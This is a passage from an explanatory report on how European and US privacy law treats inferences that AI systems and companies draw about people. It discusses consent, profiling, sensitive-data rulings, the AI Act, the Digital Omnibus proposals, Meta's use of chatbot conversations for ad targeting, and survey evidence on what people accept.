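Wachter and Mittelstadt propose requiring companies to justify "high-risk" inferences before using them on a large scale. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify and a company uses it for an important decision. The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge the inference itself.

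A video company that wants to label some customers as having poor self-control at night could argue that it uses only records from its own app. Whether the label is relevant and acceptable depends on its purpose, since offering a bedtime lock is easier to defend than choosing the best moment for an advertisement. Reliability would be the biggest problem, because the same record could result from temptation, a wish to keep watching or a frozen phone, and the company has no independent measure of temptation to check the label against. A prediction that someone will watch another episode would be easier to justify because the company can test it.

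Germany had similar rules for credit scores under a law that took effect in 2010 and is no longer in force. Companies had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and couldn't base a prediction only on someone's address.

Solove thinks most consent to data use is fictional, but he doesn't want to abolish consent. Some people want to exchange their data for a discount, and a government that decided every case for them would leave little room for choice. He would treat most agreements as "murky consent", which gives a company only weak permission. In return, the company must ask in a way that suits the risk, respect reasonable expectations, put the person's interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks to the person or to society. Elvy's invited reply, *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), also considers how to make consent more meaningful.

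The duty to put the person's interests first is hard for an assistant to follow while it is still learning what those interests are. A company could even cite the duty as a reason to watch people more closely. The duty is more useful against clear conflicts of interest, as when an assistant steers its user towards the developer's own video service.

### European law

Under the GDPR, *profiling* means using software to evaluate or predict personal matters such as someone's preferences, interests or behaviour. A company whose assistant infers what people want from their midnight records is therefore profiling them. It needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract with the person, or the company's "legitimate interests" if the person's interests and rights don't override them.

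If someone objects to being profiled for direct marketing, the company must stop. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing which video to show someone would rarely have such effects, but European regulators have said that personalised prices, or advertisements that affect people in financial difficulty, might.

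Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete them than over other personal data. In 2017, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that candidates can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. Similarly, someone could correct a log that shows the wrong time for when they opened an app, but might struggle to make the company withdraw its inference that they lack self-control.

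In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the CJEU strengthened the protection of sensitive inferences. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published these declarations online, including information about spouses and partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information are themselves sensitive. An organisation that uses such data must therefore satisfy the stricter conditions of Article 9 of the GDPR as well as the ordinary ones, according to the law firm Matheson in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. Explicit consent is one way to satisfy Article 9.

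It isn't clear how far this ruling reaches. A year of midnight viewing might indirectly reveal insomnia or depression, but almost any long record might reveal something about a person's health. In 2024 the CJEU held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. But buying medicine is much stronger evidence about someone's health than staying up late.

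The EU's AI Act also bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It separately prohibits AI that causes significant harm, or is likely to, by manipulating people or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. A streaming app that learned when someone was most tempted and offered them another episode would probably be legal, because a lost night's sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm, but a gambling app that used the same method might be illegal.

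The AI Act classes emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments Parliament approved in June 2026 as keeping the law's main provisions. But the amendments delay the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

### Changes to the GDPR under negotiation

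In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. If that definition had passed, companies might have been able to analyse some behavioural records without following the GDPR at all. In February 2026 the EU's two main data protection authorities published a joint opinion that, according to Lexgo, supported some changes but firmly opposed others. In March, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, welcomed a draft from the member states that removed several of the changes EDRi considered most dangerous.

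The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' joint position on 21 October. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. But according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, it would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data without asking people first, though people could object.

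The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system without the developer seeking them, according to a Council of the EU document. The exception might cover a developer that trained an assistant on viewing records, but it wouldn't cover one that wanted to detect depression, because that developer would be seeking sensitive information.

The proposals also cover how often websites may ask for consent to tracking. The Commission wanted to require websites to respect a single preference set in the user's browser. The Council rejected this, but would make a website wait four months before asking again after a refusal. Someone who refused tracking on 100 websites could still face 300 requests a year. None of these changes is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only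 after that.

### State law in the United States

*Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, in the Code of Colorado Regulations, requires companies to get consent for "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. For people over 13, a company doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, it deletes the conclusion within 24 hours, and it doesn't share the data or the conclusion or use them for any other purpose.

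Under this exception, an assistant might notice that someone seems unwell tonight and dim the screen, but it couldn't use the exception to build a picture of their health over a year. The Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) proposed changes to the state's privacy rules in October 2025, so some details may have changed.

California treats inferences as personal information if a company uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see such inferences even if the company generated them itself. So people in California could ask a company whether it had labelled them as having poor self-control at night, though it generally wouldn't have needed their consent to apply the label. Colorado has a consent rule for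 sensitive inferences, but it probably wouldn't cover this label unless the company used it to indicate a health condition.

### When typing rhythm counts as biometric data

People's typing rhythm can help identify them, and the pauses in it can suggest hesitation. Whether the law treats typing rhythm as biometric data often depends on whether a company uses it to identify people or to infer hesitation.

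| Law | When typing rhythm counts as biometric data |
|---|---|
| GDPR | When it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The stricter rules on biometric data apply only if the company uses it for that purpose |
| EU AI Act | It can count without identifying anyone. The Commission's guidelines include the way a person types if software uses it to infer emotions |
| Colorado | When a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification |
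| California | When a company uses it, or intends to use it, to establish identity. The law names keystroke patterns as an example |

*What is in a name*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes the GDPR's identification condition for biometric data, and *Defined Terms*, in the Code of Colorado Regulations, contains a similar one. An assistant that times pauses to see how sure someone is would therefore usually fall outside the rules on biometric data, except perhaps those in the AI Act. If it also used typing rhythm to tell which member of a couple was typing, it would be identifying people, and the stricter rules could apply.

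### Meta's use of AI chats for advertising

On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and other content it shows them. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Meta would start notifying users on 7 October and begin the change on 16 December. The change applied to the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and in Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses. It covered both voice and text chats, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*. Proton, which sells privacy software, later said the change took effect that December.

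Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) that users couldn't opt out (*Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*). Anyone who didn't want their chats to influence their ads had to stop using Meta AI, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea, where the change didn't initially apply. Proton links these exceptions to stronger privacy laws in those places, which is plausible, but the exceptions may not last.

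Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December from ad targeting, according to Fortune (2025). Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* reported that Meta also said it wouldn't target advertisements using discussions of sensitive topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation or politics.

A company that excludes a topic could still infer things about it. Someone who asks Meta AI every night at 1 a.m. for something to watch hasn't discussed their health, but the requests may suggest insomnia. Meta's reported exclusions don't cover other conclusions, such as that the person is lonely or gives in easily.

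The case illustrates the American approach to consent, in which a company gives notice and people agree by continuing to use the service. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users, many of whom may have started before they could have known that their chats would help sell them things. Under contextual integrity, the problem is that what people share to get advice is used to benefit advertisers. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, Meta would have to justify any high-risk inferences, no matter how many people kept chatting.

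### Bystanders, children and employees

When someone tells a chatbot about a friend's divorce, the friend can't refuse, even by giving up the chatbot themselves. Similarly, the barista's agreement wouldn't have covered the café customers whose conversations Siri Recap summarised. The midnight viewing record can also reveal something about a partner, for example if the person watches late only when the partner is away.

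The GDPR gives bystanders limited protection because it doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who records others for private use may have no duties under it. In 2014, though, the CJEU ruled that this exception didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. In the United States, federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent if a conversation is confidential. It is less clear how such laws apply to a device that keeps only a written summary.

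The law usually relies on parents to consent for their children. In the United States, online services need a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13. Each EU country sets an age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent for themselves to online services using their data. But a parent who consents to a child using an assistant may also be able to read what it infers, and a teenager's deleted messages and late nights may reveal things they chose not to tell their parents.

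Employees often can't refuse without risking their jobs, so European regulators doubt that their consent is usually free. Other protections matter more at work, such as the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. California requires companies to assess the risks before they use software to infer traits such as reliability or personal preferences from systematic observation of employees. Employees can also use data protection law to find out what data their employer holds on them. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used GDPR requests to defend their rights at work, and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' rights over their data.

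### Which inferences people accept

People often click "accept" and then say in surveys that they care about privacy. Solove rejects some commentators' conclusion that these people don't really care, because people often avoid thinking about things that matter to them. Inferring indifference from the click is much like inferring that someone doesn't value sleep because they watched a video at midnight.

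In a 2009 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues, 66% of American adults said they didn't want advertisements tailored to their interests. When the researchers described three common ways of collecting the data, between 73% and 86% objected, depending on the method. The increase suggests that some people accept personalisation only while they don't know how companies get their information.

Acceptance also depends on who gets the information and why. In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues used the elements of contextual integrity to build a survey that asked 1,731 American adults about 3,840 possible flows of information from smart home devices, such as a sleep monitor sending data to its manufacturer. People generally objected if the recipient would use the information for advertising or store it indefinitely, and were much more accepting if the device's owner had consented. So people seem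 to care about consent, even though the consent they give in practice is often poorly informed.

That survey mostly covered flows of data rather than conclusions drawn from the data, and people may judge the two differently. Someone might let an assistant record when they open a video app but object to the note "struggles to stop watching at night". In the study described earlier, where people saw what a language model could infer from their own chats, some were uncomfortable even with accurate inferences. A developer could similarly run a short trial on people's own devices and show them a few of the resulting conclusions before asking for consent to continue. People still couldn't foresee everything the assistant might infer, but they would have seen the kind of thing it writes about them.
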